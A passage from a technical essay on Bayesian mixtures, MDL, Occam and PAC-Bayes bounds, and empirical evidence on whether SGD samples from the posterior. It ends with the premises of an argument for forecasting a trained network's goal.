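where N is 1,024 and H_N stands for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. This comes to about 6.5.

The same argument works for any pool in which each hypothesis predicts one fixed sequence. If the mixture gives the correct symbol probability p at some step, the draw is wrong at that step with probability 1 − p, which is at most the mixture's log loss, −ln p. The expected number of errors is therefore at most ln(1/w), as Hutter notes.

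The mixture gives the wrong symbol a probability of 1/1,024 at first and more than 10% only in the last few steps. The draw gives the correct symbol a probability of one at most steps, but zero at six or seven. Each of those errors has a squared difference of 2, so the expected total is about 13, ten times the mixture's. The draw's log loss is infinite unless the first draw is the true hypothesis, which has a chance of one in 1,024.

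In general, the expected squared error of a posterior draw is the mixture's squared error plus the variance of the hypotheses' predictions around their average. Drawing one hypothesis therefore adds almost no error when those with substantial weight agree, but it adds error at every step where their predictions differ.

The figure of 6.5 errors also depends on the forecaster continuing to watch and drawing again after each error. Suppose instead that the forecaster draws once, after seeing 1,000 ones, and uses that hypothesis from then on. Of the 24 surviving hypotheses, 23 will switch to 0s within the next 23 steps. The forecaster therefore has a 23/24 chance of having chosen a hypothesis that fits all 1,000 observations but will soon switch and be wrong at every step after that.

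The mixture has no extra information at that moment. It also gives probability 23/24 to a later switch, and a forecaster who froze its weights would eventually predict 0s too. But the mixture's probabilities show this uncertainty, while the drawn hypothesis gives probability one to the future it predicts.

Averaging helps less with forecasts of the distant future. Hutter proves that static MDL's probabilities for the whole infinite future converge to the true ones, as the mixture's do. Neither result gives a rate of convergence, because two hypotheses can agree for any number of steps before an observation separates them.

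### When the top hypothesis does well

The switching hypotheses make the same predictions for past data but different ones for future data. Hypotheses about a coin with a fixed bias can't diverge in this way, because each gives heads the same probability at every toss. In *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*, Poland and Hutter (2006) asked whether the top hypothesis does better with such coins.

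Static MDL's total error can still be exponentially large. In one example, the true hypothesis is a fair coin and its rivals give heads a probability of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from the truth as the one before. All the hypotheses have equal priors. With about a million of them, static MDL's total squared error is at least 12,000, while the mixture's is at most 14.

But this total builds up very slowly. For a coin that takes 20 bits to describe, the expected squared error after n tosses is at most about 20/n, so after 100,000 tosses the top hypothesis is typically off by no more than about 0.014. Over n tosses, these squared errors add up to at most about 20 times the natural logarithm of n, so the total can't reach 12,000 before about 10^260 tosses. In the switching example, the error stays large for about 1/w steps. Poland and Hutter call that behaviour critical and the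 slow build-up here tolerable.

They also prove that the total error is small, in proportion to the true coin's description length, if simple rivals aren't too close to the true probability. It is enough that any rival with a j-bit description is at least about 2^-j away. This holds if the hypotheses are finite binary fractions, each described by writing out its digits. In simulations with such a code, the total error was at most about half the true coin's description length in bits.

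Light tails, a condition on all the priors together, can also help. Priors have light tails if they still add up to at most one after each is raised to some power below one, so the priors of complex hypotheses must shrink quickly. Poland and Hutter cite results for independent data that, under this condition, give a rapidly falling upper bound on the error at each time. The switching example shows that light tails aren't enough when observations can depend on time or on one another. Reducing its 1,024 equal priors slightly can satisfy the condition, but the early errors remain.

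Like the mixture, the forecaster can predict well without finding the true hypothesis. In one of Poland and Hutter's examples, the true source prints 0s forever and has a prior of 1/8. A rival hypothesis assigns probability 2^-t to a 1 at step t. If the rival has the remaining 7/8 of the prior, its score never falls below 1/4, so it always outscores the true source, whose score stays at 1/8. But the rival's predictions soon become almost indistinguishable from the true source's.

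### The shortest program

A more literal use of Occam's razor is to find the shortest program that prints the data and ignore all the others. *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) examines how well this method predicts. If Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x, the score 2^-Km(x) is the largest single term in Solomonoff's sum over programs.

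This one term is often nearly as large as the whole sum. The mixture's code length for x is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigns to x. Leonid Levin proved that Km(x) exceeds this code length by at most about 2 log₂ Km(x) bits plus a constant. For a string whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, that is about 20 bits plus the constant. For typical sequences from any computable random source, the gap stays below a fixed number of bits, however long the sequence gets. These results, known as coding theorems, do not guarantee that the shortest program predicts nearly as well as the mixture.

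A single hypothesis can score close to the mixture and still make very different predictions, because a prediction is the ratio of two scores. If each score is within a factor of two of the mixture's, their ratio can be off by a factor of four. That is the difference between a probability of 1/4 and a probability of one, and people would act very differently on the two.

Hutter turns this into a counterexample by designing a universal machine. One 64-bit program prints 0s forever. All but one of the other 64-bit programs print some number of 0s and then a 1, with a different number for each program. The remaining 64-bit string makes the machine run an ordinary universal machine on whatever follows. Suppose the true sequence is all 0s. At each of the first 2^64 − 2 steps (about 18 quintillion), some 64-bit program fits the past and predicts a 1, so the forecaster gives 1 and 0 equal scores.

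This is the switching example again, with programs as the hypotheses. The mixture handles it easily, because the one program that predicts a 1 has the same weight as each of the many that predict a 0. The mixture's probabilities for the wrong symbol add up to about 44 over all the steps.

Noise causes a further problem, because scores of the form 2^-Km(x) are always powers of two. For binary data, the normalised prediction can therefore only be 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/5 and so on. If a coin lands heads with probability 5/12, every available prediction is off by at least 1/12, however much data there is. Two-part MDL avoids this because its hypotheses can be probability distributions.

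The machine is contrived, and Hutter doesn't suggest that the shortest program fails on sequences people meet in practice. But the machine needs only 64 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, so the usual argument that reasonable machines differ by a short translator doesn't exclude it. Anyone who relies on the shortest program has to assume something more about the machine or the data.

### What a single hypothesis does guarantee

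A single hypothesis has a much better guarantee if the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The proof takes a few lines.

Suppose a hypothesis gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of the cases in that distribution. The chance that it gets n independent examples all right is (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). For a hypothesis with prior w, call the error rate too high if it exceeds

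(ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n,

where δ is the risk that the forecaster is willing to take. A hypothesis with an error rate above this value has a chance of less than w × δ of fitting all the examples. The priors add up to at most one, so the chance that any such hypothesis in the whole pool fits all the examples is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every hypothesis that fits the data perfectly has an error rate no higher than this value. This result is known as the Occam bound.

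For a hypothesis with a prior of 2^-1000, 100,000 examples and a 1% risk that the bound fails, the numerator is 693 + 4.6, so the error rate is at most about 0.7%. The bound depends on the logarithm of the prior, as the mixture's bound does, and doesn't have the exponential penalty of static MDL.

The original example depends on the steps not being sampled independently. If the switching hypotheses had to predict the symbols at 1,000 steps chosen independently at random from the first 1,023, the one that switches at step 1,000 would be wrong on 24 of those 1,023 steps, and its chance of getting all 1,000 predictions right would be less than one in ten billion. In the original example, it makes no errors in the first 999 steps because all its errors come later, in the part the forecaster hasn't seen.

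The Occam bound holds for all the hypotheses that fit the data at once, so it applies whether the developer takes the top hypothesis, draws one at random or finds one by gradient descent. The true source doesn't have to be in the pool, but the developer must fix the priors before looking at the data. Otherwise, the developer could give a prior of one half to whatever hypothesis happened to fit.

For a neural network, the obvious prior gives a useless bound. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each takes 16 million bits to write down, so ln(1/w) is about 11 million. With a million examples, the bound limits the error rate to 1,100%, which researchers call vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that many bounds for modern networks are vacuous, largely because the networks have so many parameters.

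The PAC-Bayes framework can give tighter bounds. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and "probably" refers to the risk δ. Instead of one hypothesis, the developer chooses a distribution Q over hypotheses, which may depend on the data, and compares it with a prior distribution P. A standard form of the bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) ÷ 2n),

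where the averages are over hypotheses drawn from Q, and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P. If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis, the divergence is ln(1/w), as in the Occam bound. The square root is the price of allowing some training errors. In the example with 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, it adds about 6 percentage points to the training error, where the Occam bound for a perfect fit gave 0.7%.

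A distribution has an advantage when many settings of the weights fit equally well. Suppose the settings that fit the data together hold 2^-100,000 of the prior, and Q covers them all in proportion to their priors. The divergence is then 100,000 × ln 2, or about 69,000, however small each setting's prior is. With a million examples, the bound on the average error is about 19%, which is no longer vacuous. When each hypothesis either fits the data or fails, this Q is the posterior, so the bound applies to a setting drawn from it.

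Researchers can also choose a better prior. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions centring the prior on the network before fine-tuning, so that the bound's complexity term reflects only what fine-tuning changed. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* considers choosing a prompt for a fixed model. Under a uniform prior, a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a complexity term of about 230. This is much smaller than the term for a network's weights, but still too large to give a useful bound with a hundred examples. The paper therefore uses more informative priors over prompts.

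Such methods now give bounds for large systems. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) cites non-vacuous bounds even for language models with billions of parameters, and stresses that these bounds need priors that put enough weight on good predictors. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) derives such bounds for language models that act as judges, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does so for reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. A single trained network can therefore have a mathematical guarantee, as the average can.

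### When the inputs change

The guarantee covers new cases from the distribution that supplied the training examples. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* defines the examples as independent draws from a single distribution and the true error as the error rate on that same distribution. The proof of the Occam bound also needs this assumption, because correct answers on the examples are evidence against a high error rate only if errors had a fair chance to appear in the sample.

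The guarantee weakens quickly under distribution shift. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in use as it was in training, the error rate can grow by a factor of at most k. Suppose the bound limits the error rate to 0.7%, and the network is wrong on every input of a kind that made up 0.7% of the training distribution. If that kind makes up half the inputs in use, the network is wrong half the time, even though the original bound was correct. For inputs that never occurred in training, k is infinite and there is no guarantee.

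If the coin in CoinRun is always at the right-hand end, a program that runs to the right could fit any number of training levels. The Occam bound would correctly guarantee that the program does well on more levels of this kind, but it allows an error rate of 100% on levels with the coin somewhere else. Collecting ten times as many of the original levels would tighten the guarantee for levels like them, but the bound would still allow a 100% error rate on the others.

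The mixture's guarantee extends past such a shift, because the true source in Solomonoff's theorem generates the entire sequence, including the change. Suppose the only two hypotheses are "the reward is at the coin" and "the reward is at the right-hand end", and the second has 1,024 times the prior of the first. Ordinary levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, don't change this ratio. At the first level with a moved coin, the mixture therefore gives the coin hypothesis a weight of 1/1,025 and will almost certainly predict the wrong place. Once the mixture is updated on where the reward was, all the weight goes to the coin hypothesis, so the total log loss is ln 1,025, or about 6.9.

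A forecaster who used only the top hypothesis and updated that choice after each level would also recover after one error here, since there is only one wrong hypothesis to eliminate. With many wrong hypotheses, this forecaster might make a separate error for each, while the mixture would make roughly the logarithm of their number. A network with frozen weights can't eliminate any, so it can make the same mistake on every level where the coin has moved.

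## What kind of single hypothesis training returns

A frozen network uses one hypothesis, and there are at least three accounts of how training arrives at it. Training lowers the loss, so it might return the top hypothesis or one close to it. It also starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so it might work like a random draw from the posterior. Or the result might depend on the path training takes through the space of weights, which is shaped by the step size and other details that aren't part of any posterior.

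Repeated training can help distinguish these accounts. Suppose a developer trains a thousand networks on the same data from different random starts, and one hypothesis has a posterior of 0.2. If training returns the top hypothesis, all thousand runs should end at the same hypothesis. If it returns posterior draws, about 200 runs should end at the hypothesis with posterior 0.2, whatever the step size. If the result depends on the path training takes, the frequencies will shift when the developer changes the step size or the optimiser, the rule that turns slopes into steps. Differences between runs are therefore evidence that training doesn't simply return the top hypothesis, but they alone don't distinguish posterior draws from path dependence.

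### What "most probable" counts

"Most probable" has no definite meaning until someone decides what to count. Take a network with two weights, u and w, that multiplies its input by both. Each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, with prior probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The nine settings of the weights compute only three functions:

| Function | Settings that compute it | Total prior |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | Both weights 1, or both −1 | 0.29 |
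| Always output zero | The five settings that contain a zero | 0.51 |
| Reverse the input's sign | One weight 1 and the other −1 | 0.20 |

The most probable setting is u = w = 1, which has a prior of 0.25 and copies the input. But the most probable function always outputs zero, even though none of the five settings that compute it has a prior above 0.15.

Real networks have continuous weights, so any exact setting has probability zero, and the "most probable setting" is the peak of a probability density. That peak depends on how the weights are represented. If a weight w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is flat and no value is most probable. If a programmer stores the square root of w instead, the density of the stored number rises steadily and peaks at 1. The weight now has a most probable value, though the network's possible behaviours and their probabilities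 have not changed.

Measuring the probability of a region of weight space avoids this problem, because that probability stays the same however the weights are written. The prior in this research is usually the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated that the region around Pythia 31M, a small language model, holds about one part in 10^360,000,000 (2 to the power of minus 1.2 billion) of that prior. The region consisted of nearby weight settings whose predictions differed from the trained model's by less than 0.01 on average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their method tends to underestimate such volumes, so the true share may be larger.

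A function's probability is the total probability of all the regions of weight space that compute it. Programs are distinct from functions, since a long program and a short one can compute the same function. The length of a function's shortest program doesn't determine the share of weight space that computes the function, although researchers have found that the two are related. So the claim that training finds "the most probable hypothesis" can be true of functions but false of weight settings, or the other way round.

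### How often training reaches each function

In the best-known test of the posterior-draw account, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared each function's posterior probability with how often stochastic gradient descent (SGD) reaches that function.

In their main experiment, they trained a network to classify images of handwritten digits as even or odd. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and they trained it on 10,000 images until it classified all of them correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images, treating each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible lists of answers as a function. They repeated the training a million times from fresh random weights and counted how often each list came up.

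Here, a function's posterior probability is how often it appears among networks with random starting weights that classify every training image correctly. Almost no random network classifies 10,000 images correctly, so collecting enough of them would take too long. Mingard and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide. With squared error as the loss, they could sample from this posterior directly, and they took a million samples.

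The two sets of frequencies were close. The two samples shared 913 functions, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. For the most frequent functions, the two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten, while the average function that fits the training data has a probability of about 10^-30. The average error on the test images was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

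This result counts against the top-hypothesis account, at least for functions. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the runs, and they came up roughly in proportion to their posteriors. If training always found the top function, every run would have returned the same one.

Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, on pictures of clothing. They also tested a recurrent network on film reviews and a small network on radar measurements of the upper atmosphere. The optimisers included Adam and Adagrad, variants of SGD that adjust the step size separately for each weight. The posterior strongly favoured functions with low error, which also tended to be simple. They measured simplicity by how many inputs lie close to a boundary between two answers. They concluded that the preference for simple functions comes mainly from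 the network's architecture and exists before training starts.

The Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Many experiments also used cross-entropy, the usual logarithmic loss, instead of squared error, which required a further approximation and gave a looser match. The researchers could compare only those of the 10^30 functions that were frequent enough to appear in a sample, which leaves out nearly all of them. About 23,000 of the million SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample.

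The 913 shared functions may also be weaker evidence than they appear. Mingard and colleagues found that each test image had its own chance of being misclassified, roughly independent of the others. A function's probability is then close to the product of 100 single-image probabilities, so any two methods that misclassify the same images at similar rates would also agree on the functions.

All the test images came from the same collection as the training images. Networks that gave the same 100 answers counted as the same function, however much they differed on other inputs. The experiment therefore can't show whether SGD and the posterior agree on new kinds of input, which is where hypotheses about goals make different predictions.

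One comparison in the same work suggests that the path training takes affects which function it returns. In theory, gradient descent with infinitely small steps on an infinitely wide network also produces a known distribution over functions. The researchers drew ten million samples from this distribution, but the samples missed functions that about a third of the SGD runs had found. They suspected that the infinitely small steps caused the difference but had not confirmed it.

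### Comparing trained networks with random ones

A draw from the posterior over weight settings is a random network that fits the training data. If training returns such draws, trained networks should generalise about as well as randomly sampled networks that fit the data. A related claim, the volume hypothesis, is that among the weight settings that fit the data, those that generalise well take up much more volume than those that don't.

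Tests of this claim disagreed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the experiments differed in size. Peleg and Hein sampled random weights until a network fitted a training set of at most 32 examples, and these networks generalised worse than ones trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues used far more data and a method from physics, and found that typical low-loss networks often did at least as well as trained ones.

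Pakman and colleagues studied sizes in between, with networks whose weights could only be 1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, and so 2^75,958 possible settings. A computer wandered among these settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and became less likely to enter any combination of training and test accuracy the more often it had been there. A running tally of the visits then gives an estimate of how many settings have each combination. Random networks that fit the training data nearly all have test accuracies close to one value, so the researchers compared that value with SGD's accuracy. This table gives SGD's lead in percentage points, for ten-way classification:

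| Data and network | 30 training images | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base network | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Digits, wider | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Clothing, base network | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Clothing, deeper | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Clothing, wider | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

With 30 images, the base network typically scored 28.5% on the digits when its weights were drawn at random from the posterior and 55.9% when SGD trained it. SGD's networks were therefore much better than typical posterior draws. SGD's lead shrank in every case between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600, it shrank in three cases and grew slightly in the other three, so these results don't establish that it would disappear with more data. Mingard and colleagues found a close match between SGD and the posterior with 10,000 images, which would fit a disappearing lead, but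 their task had only two classes and their networks had ordinary weights.

Whether the volume hypothesis holds also depends on the network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simple model that multiplies several matrices of weights together. It proves that the hypothesis holds when there are many matrices relative to their width, but fails when the matrices are wide relative to their number, in which case gradient descent is necessary for good generalisation.

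Other work measured volumes around particular networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that "poisoned" solutions, which fit the ordinary training data but generalise poorly, take up much less of weight space than normal solutions. Scherlis and Belrose likewise found smaller regions around overfitted networks. Differences in volume can explain why training rarely ends at such solutions, but this is a much looser claim than saying that training finds each function with exactly its posterior frequency.

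### Where the noise in training leads

SGD computes each step from a small batch of examples, which makes the step partly random. This noise differs from the noise in Langevin dynamics, a method that adds a specific kind of random noise to gradient descent and in principle produces draws from the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose note that Langevin dynamics would take unrealistically long to do this.

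Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show the difference with two weights, u and w, and the loss (uwx − y)², where x is the input and y the desired output. If the best product uw is 2, all pairs with that product, such as u = 4 and w = 0.5, have the same loss. A posterior that starts from a uniform prior spreads along the whole curve of such pairs. Gradient descent with tiny steps and no noise keeps u² − w² at its starting value, so the starting weights determine where on the curve it stops.

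Noise from small batches shrinks u² − w² towards zero, so SGD ends near u = w = 1.41 or u = w = −1.41. More noise speeds this up, but any amount is enough if training runs long enough. Added Langevin noise instead makes the weights drift apart along the curve. Ziyin and colleagues prove a general version of the small-batch result for any loss that stays the same when one group of weights is multiplied by some factor and another is divided by it. Transformers have many such groups, as do networks built from the common ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero.

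SGD therefore does not draw individual weight settings from the posterior in these networks. But the settings u = 4, w = 0.5 and u = w ≈ 1.41 compute the same function, since both double the input. SGD could visit only one setting on each curve of equivalent settings and still reach every function in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is therefore compatible with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found.

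A simpler model in the same work multiplies its input by a single weight v. If the errors in the data follow a bell curve, so does the standard Bayesian posterior for v. SGD's long-run distribution has heavy tails, so values far from the best one are more likely than under the posterior. How heavy the tails are depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, divided by the batch size. No posterior depends on these quantities. Because each value of v is a different function, the two distributions differ over functions as well as weights.

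Scherlis and Belrose think that real training probably does not sample from the posterior, and they propose a weaker hypothesis. The optimiser may concentrate on some settings and avoid others within a low-loss region, but the chance of ending in each region could still be proportional to its prior volume. Their volume measurements are consistent with this hypothesis.

### Volume near a solution, and when SGD gets there

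Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, describes how a posterior behaves when many weight settings compute the same function. It measures how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as the loss threshold falls. If the loss for two weights u and v is u² + v², the settings with a loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If the loss is u² alone, they form a strip whose area is proportional to the square root of ε, because the loss doesn't depend on v. The exponent of ε, here 1 or 1/2, is the local learning coefficient. A smaller coefficient means that more settings near the solution are almost as good.

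Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give the standard approximation for the posterior weight of a region. With n examples, the negative logarithm of that weight is roughly

n × (average loss) + λ × ln n,

up to a constant shared by all regions, where λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose two regions have the same loss, with coefficients of 50 and 40. With 10,000 examples, the region with the smaller coefficient has about 10,000^10, or 10^40, times the posterior weight of the other, if one ignores the formula's smaller terms.

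The formula ranks regions but does not predict when SGD will reach them. Cullen and colleagues study this in grokking, where a network first memorises its training examples and answers new cases correctly only after much more training. Their networks learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by a prime. They derive a lower learning coefficient for the solution that generalises than for the one that memorises. With the data fixed, the posterior ranking stays the same throughout training, but the network can remain at the memorising solution for a long time. A developer who stopped the run during that time would get a hypothesis with a far lower posterior than the generalising solution.

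In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to include this difficulty of movement in the theory by modeling SGD late in training as a particle diffusing through a porous material, where some places are hard to reach. Under their assumptions, the long-run distribution in a small part of weight space is a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power that depends on how easily SGD can move there.

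In one test, researchers trained many small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD's solutions fell into one cluster more often than the estimated posterior predicted. After the tempering correction, the two distributions differed by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of only 0.009. The researchers chose a length scale in the correction by comparing the theory with SGD's observed solutions, so some agreement was to be expected. The theory doesn't fully cover Adam, and it assumes that training comes close to a steady state.

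The trained network and the posterior can also change together as the amount of data grows. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a single attention layer, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words affect each output. The layer had to copy the previous symbol in a sequence. They calculated a posterior over attention patterns by summing the probabilities of all the weight settings that produce each pattern. At around 300 training sequences, the most probable pattern switched abruptly from attending to all positions equally to attending to the previous one. Both Bayesian sampling and ordinary training with Adam showed the switch.

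The posterior can also favour a hypothesis that SGD cannot find in practice. *Proof idea*, a sketch by the researcher Lucius Bushnaq, describes SGD as a low-compute approximation of Bayesian learning and gives parity as a case where it fails. Suppose the task is to predict whether an unknown subset of 100 bits contains an odd number of 1s. There are 2^100 possible subsets, and each random example rules out about half of those that remain, so a Bayesian learner needs little more than 100 examples. But a guessed subset with one wrong bit predicts no better than chance, so a learner that improves its guess in small steps gets almost no signal that it is close.

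### How far apart training runs end up

Comparing runs that differ only in an accident, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights and data order, shows how much such accidents affect the result. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made extremely small changes to the weights early in training, and otherwise identical runs reliably ended at different low-loss solutions. The same changes had much less effect later in training. This sensitivity doesn't rule out that the trained network is a draw from the posterior, since a coin toss is just as sensitive to small changes and still gives heads half the time.

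Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found better evidence against it in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*. They trained nine-layer image classifiers and varied only the overall size of the random starting weights. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every version classified at least 99.5% of the training images correctly, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely changed this spread.

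These networks should have similar priors over functions despite their different starting weights, which weakens a possible Bayesian reply that different weights mean a different prior. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size, so doubling all the weights that feed such a layer hardly changes the function it computes. Larger weights do affect the path of training, because a step of a given length changes them by a smaller proportion.

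The dependence on the starting weights was far weaker under other training methods:

| Training method, with batches of 128 | Spread in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| Adam, same learning rate | 4.3 |
| SGD, ten times the learning rate, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| SGD, well-tuned standard recipe | 0.0 |

The standard recipe also reached 94.2% accuracy. Das and colleagues conclude that the influence of the starting weights depends on the whole training procedure. Because the spread changes so much with the optimiser and the learning rate, a single posterior over functions can't describe all these networks. But developers of a well-tuned system have less reason to worry about which starting weights they happened to draw.

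For language models, the evidence comes mostly from Pythia, a family of openly published models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new versions, using nine random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) differed across five seeds at each size.

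The models became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning how common each token is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though every model's predictions were improving. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. The models agreed most on common tokens and on words such as "the", while their predictions of rare tokens ended further apart than at the start of training.

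*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) reports that two of the 410-million-weight models ended up much further from the rest than the rest were from one another. Both had sudden rises in loss during training.

If models continue to become more alike as they get larger, whether training returns a posterior draw or a path-dependent solution may matter less for ordinary text. However, the largest model in these comparisons was tiny by current standards, and the tests used text similar to the training data. The results on rare tokens suggest that models agree least where the training data provide the least evidence, and unfamiliar situations are a more extreme case of that.

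### An error bound for averaging over weights

Even if nobody knows exactly what training returns, we can ask how well an ideal Bayesian learner would do with the same network. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves a bound for such a learner that is much like Solomonoff's. SLT is singular learning theory, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, the field that includes Solomonoff induction.

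The learner receives inputs x one at a time and predicts a label y, either 0 or 1, for each. A network with weights w gives the label a probability f(y | x, w). Before any data, the learner gives equal weight to all settings within a large box in weight space. After each label, it updates by Bayes' theorem and predicts with the average over all settings. As with Solomonoff's mixture, multiplying its successive predictions gives its probability for the whole list of N labels:

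mixture's probability = average over the box of f(y₁ | x₁, w) × … × f(y_N | x_N, w).

Any setting w* that predicts well has a region of settings around it that behave almost identically. For every possible input and label, each setting in the region assigns a probability whose base-2 logarithm is within ε of the logarithm for w*. If this region takes up a fraction 2^-C of the box, then C is the number of bits needed to locate w* to this precision.

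Dropping every setting outside the region can only lower the average. Inside the region, each setting gives each label at least 2^-ε times the probability that w* gives it, and so gives the whole list at least 2^-Nε times as much. Therefore

mixture's probability ≥ 2^-C × 2^-Nε × (probability that w* gives the labels).

Taking negative logarithms turns this into a limit on the total log loss, in bits:

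mixture's loss ≤ loss of w* + C + Nε.

This is dominance again, with the volume of a region replacing the prior of a single program. The term Nε appears because the weights are continuous and a region of zero width would have no volume.

Suppose one million weights matter, and each must be specified to within 1/1,024 of its range. That takes 10 bits per weight, so C is 10 million bits. If ε is 0.001 and there are a billion predictions, Nε adds another million. The mixture's extra loss is then at most 11 million bits, or 0.011 bits per prediction.

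With more data, locating w* more precisely gives a better limit. If the predictions change in proportion to the weights, halving ε adds one bit for each of the million weights but also halves Nε. Beyond two billion predictions, the reduction in Nε exceeds the added million bits. The best limit therefore grows slowly, by about a million bits each time the data double, while Solomonoff's limit stays fixed because each program has a positive prior of its own.

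The proof doesn't require the inputs to be independent or to come from one distribution. They can change from outdoor photographs to indoor ones halfway through. It does assume that, once its own input is known, each label doesn't depend on earlier inputs or labels. Because the bound has to hold for any inputs, the settings in the region must match w* on every possible input, while in singular learning theory they only have to match it on average over the training distribution. The stricter condition usually makes the region smaller, so locating it takes more bits.

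The estimate of 1.2 billion bits for Pythia 31M gives a rough idea of scale, though it is based on an average over data rather than on every possible input. Spread over 100 billion predictions, it would be 0.012 bits per prediction. Like Solomonoff's bound, this one limits only the total, so most of the extra loss could come just after the inputs change.

Bushnaq proves the bound for the average over weights, not for one trained network. The first equation holds only because the learner averages over all weight settings and updates after every label. A frozen network does neither, so it can keep making the same error after the inputs change, as in CoinRun. Even if SGD were shown to return an exact posterior draw, that single draw would still lack the mixture's guarantee.

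### Networks as universal machines

The bound measures simplicity by volume in weight space, while Solomonoff's measures it by program length. To connect them, Bushnaq considers a mixture of programs on a universal machine with limited memory and running time. This mixture satisfies a similar bound, in which its loss is at most that of any program within the limits plus that program's length in bits. He then offers two conjectures about replacing one mixture with the other.

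According to Conjecture 1, the mixture of programs predicts nearly as well as any setting w* of a network. The extra loss would be the number of bits needed to locate w* and to describe the network's architecture to the machine, plus a small rounding error per prediction. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, since a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any precision.

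Conjecture 2 is the reverse claim that the mixture over a network's weights would predict nearly as well as any program within the limits. Its extra loss would be the program's length, plus the bits needed to build the universal machine out of the network's weights, plus Nε. If both conjectures were true, switching from programs to networks would be much like switching from one programming language to another.

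Bushnaq expects Conjecture 2 to fail for networks in general. In his proof, a network is any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials behave like random programs. The conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a universal machine, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out intermediate steps, but he has not managed to prove it even for these. The weights that a short program leaves unused must not disturb the calculation, whatever their values, and his attempts to ensure this multiply the program's length by a factor greater than one.

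In the discussion under *Proof idea*, one commenter argues that program length enters Solomonoff's theory through the choice of prior, so a network's learning coefficient has no automatic connection to it. Bushnaq answers that if a network can simulate a universal machine, shorter programs leave more weights free and so take up more volume, without anyone choosing a prior that favours them. The exchange ends with program length, plus some overhead, as an upper bound on the learning coefficient. The coefficient can still be much smaller, because a network may have a simpler way to compute the same function than running a program. A function can therefore take up a large share of weight space even if its shortest program is long.

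## The argument from the most probable goal-program, premise by premise

People who forecast the goals of future AI systems often reason as if training searched through programs and preferred the short ones. Written out in full, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training acts like taking a prior that favours simple programs and updating it on the training data.
2. Among the goal-programs that fit the data, those with goal G have the most posterior weight.
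3. Training returns the most probable program.
4. Therefore, the trained network will pursue goal G.

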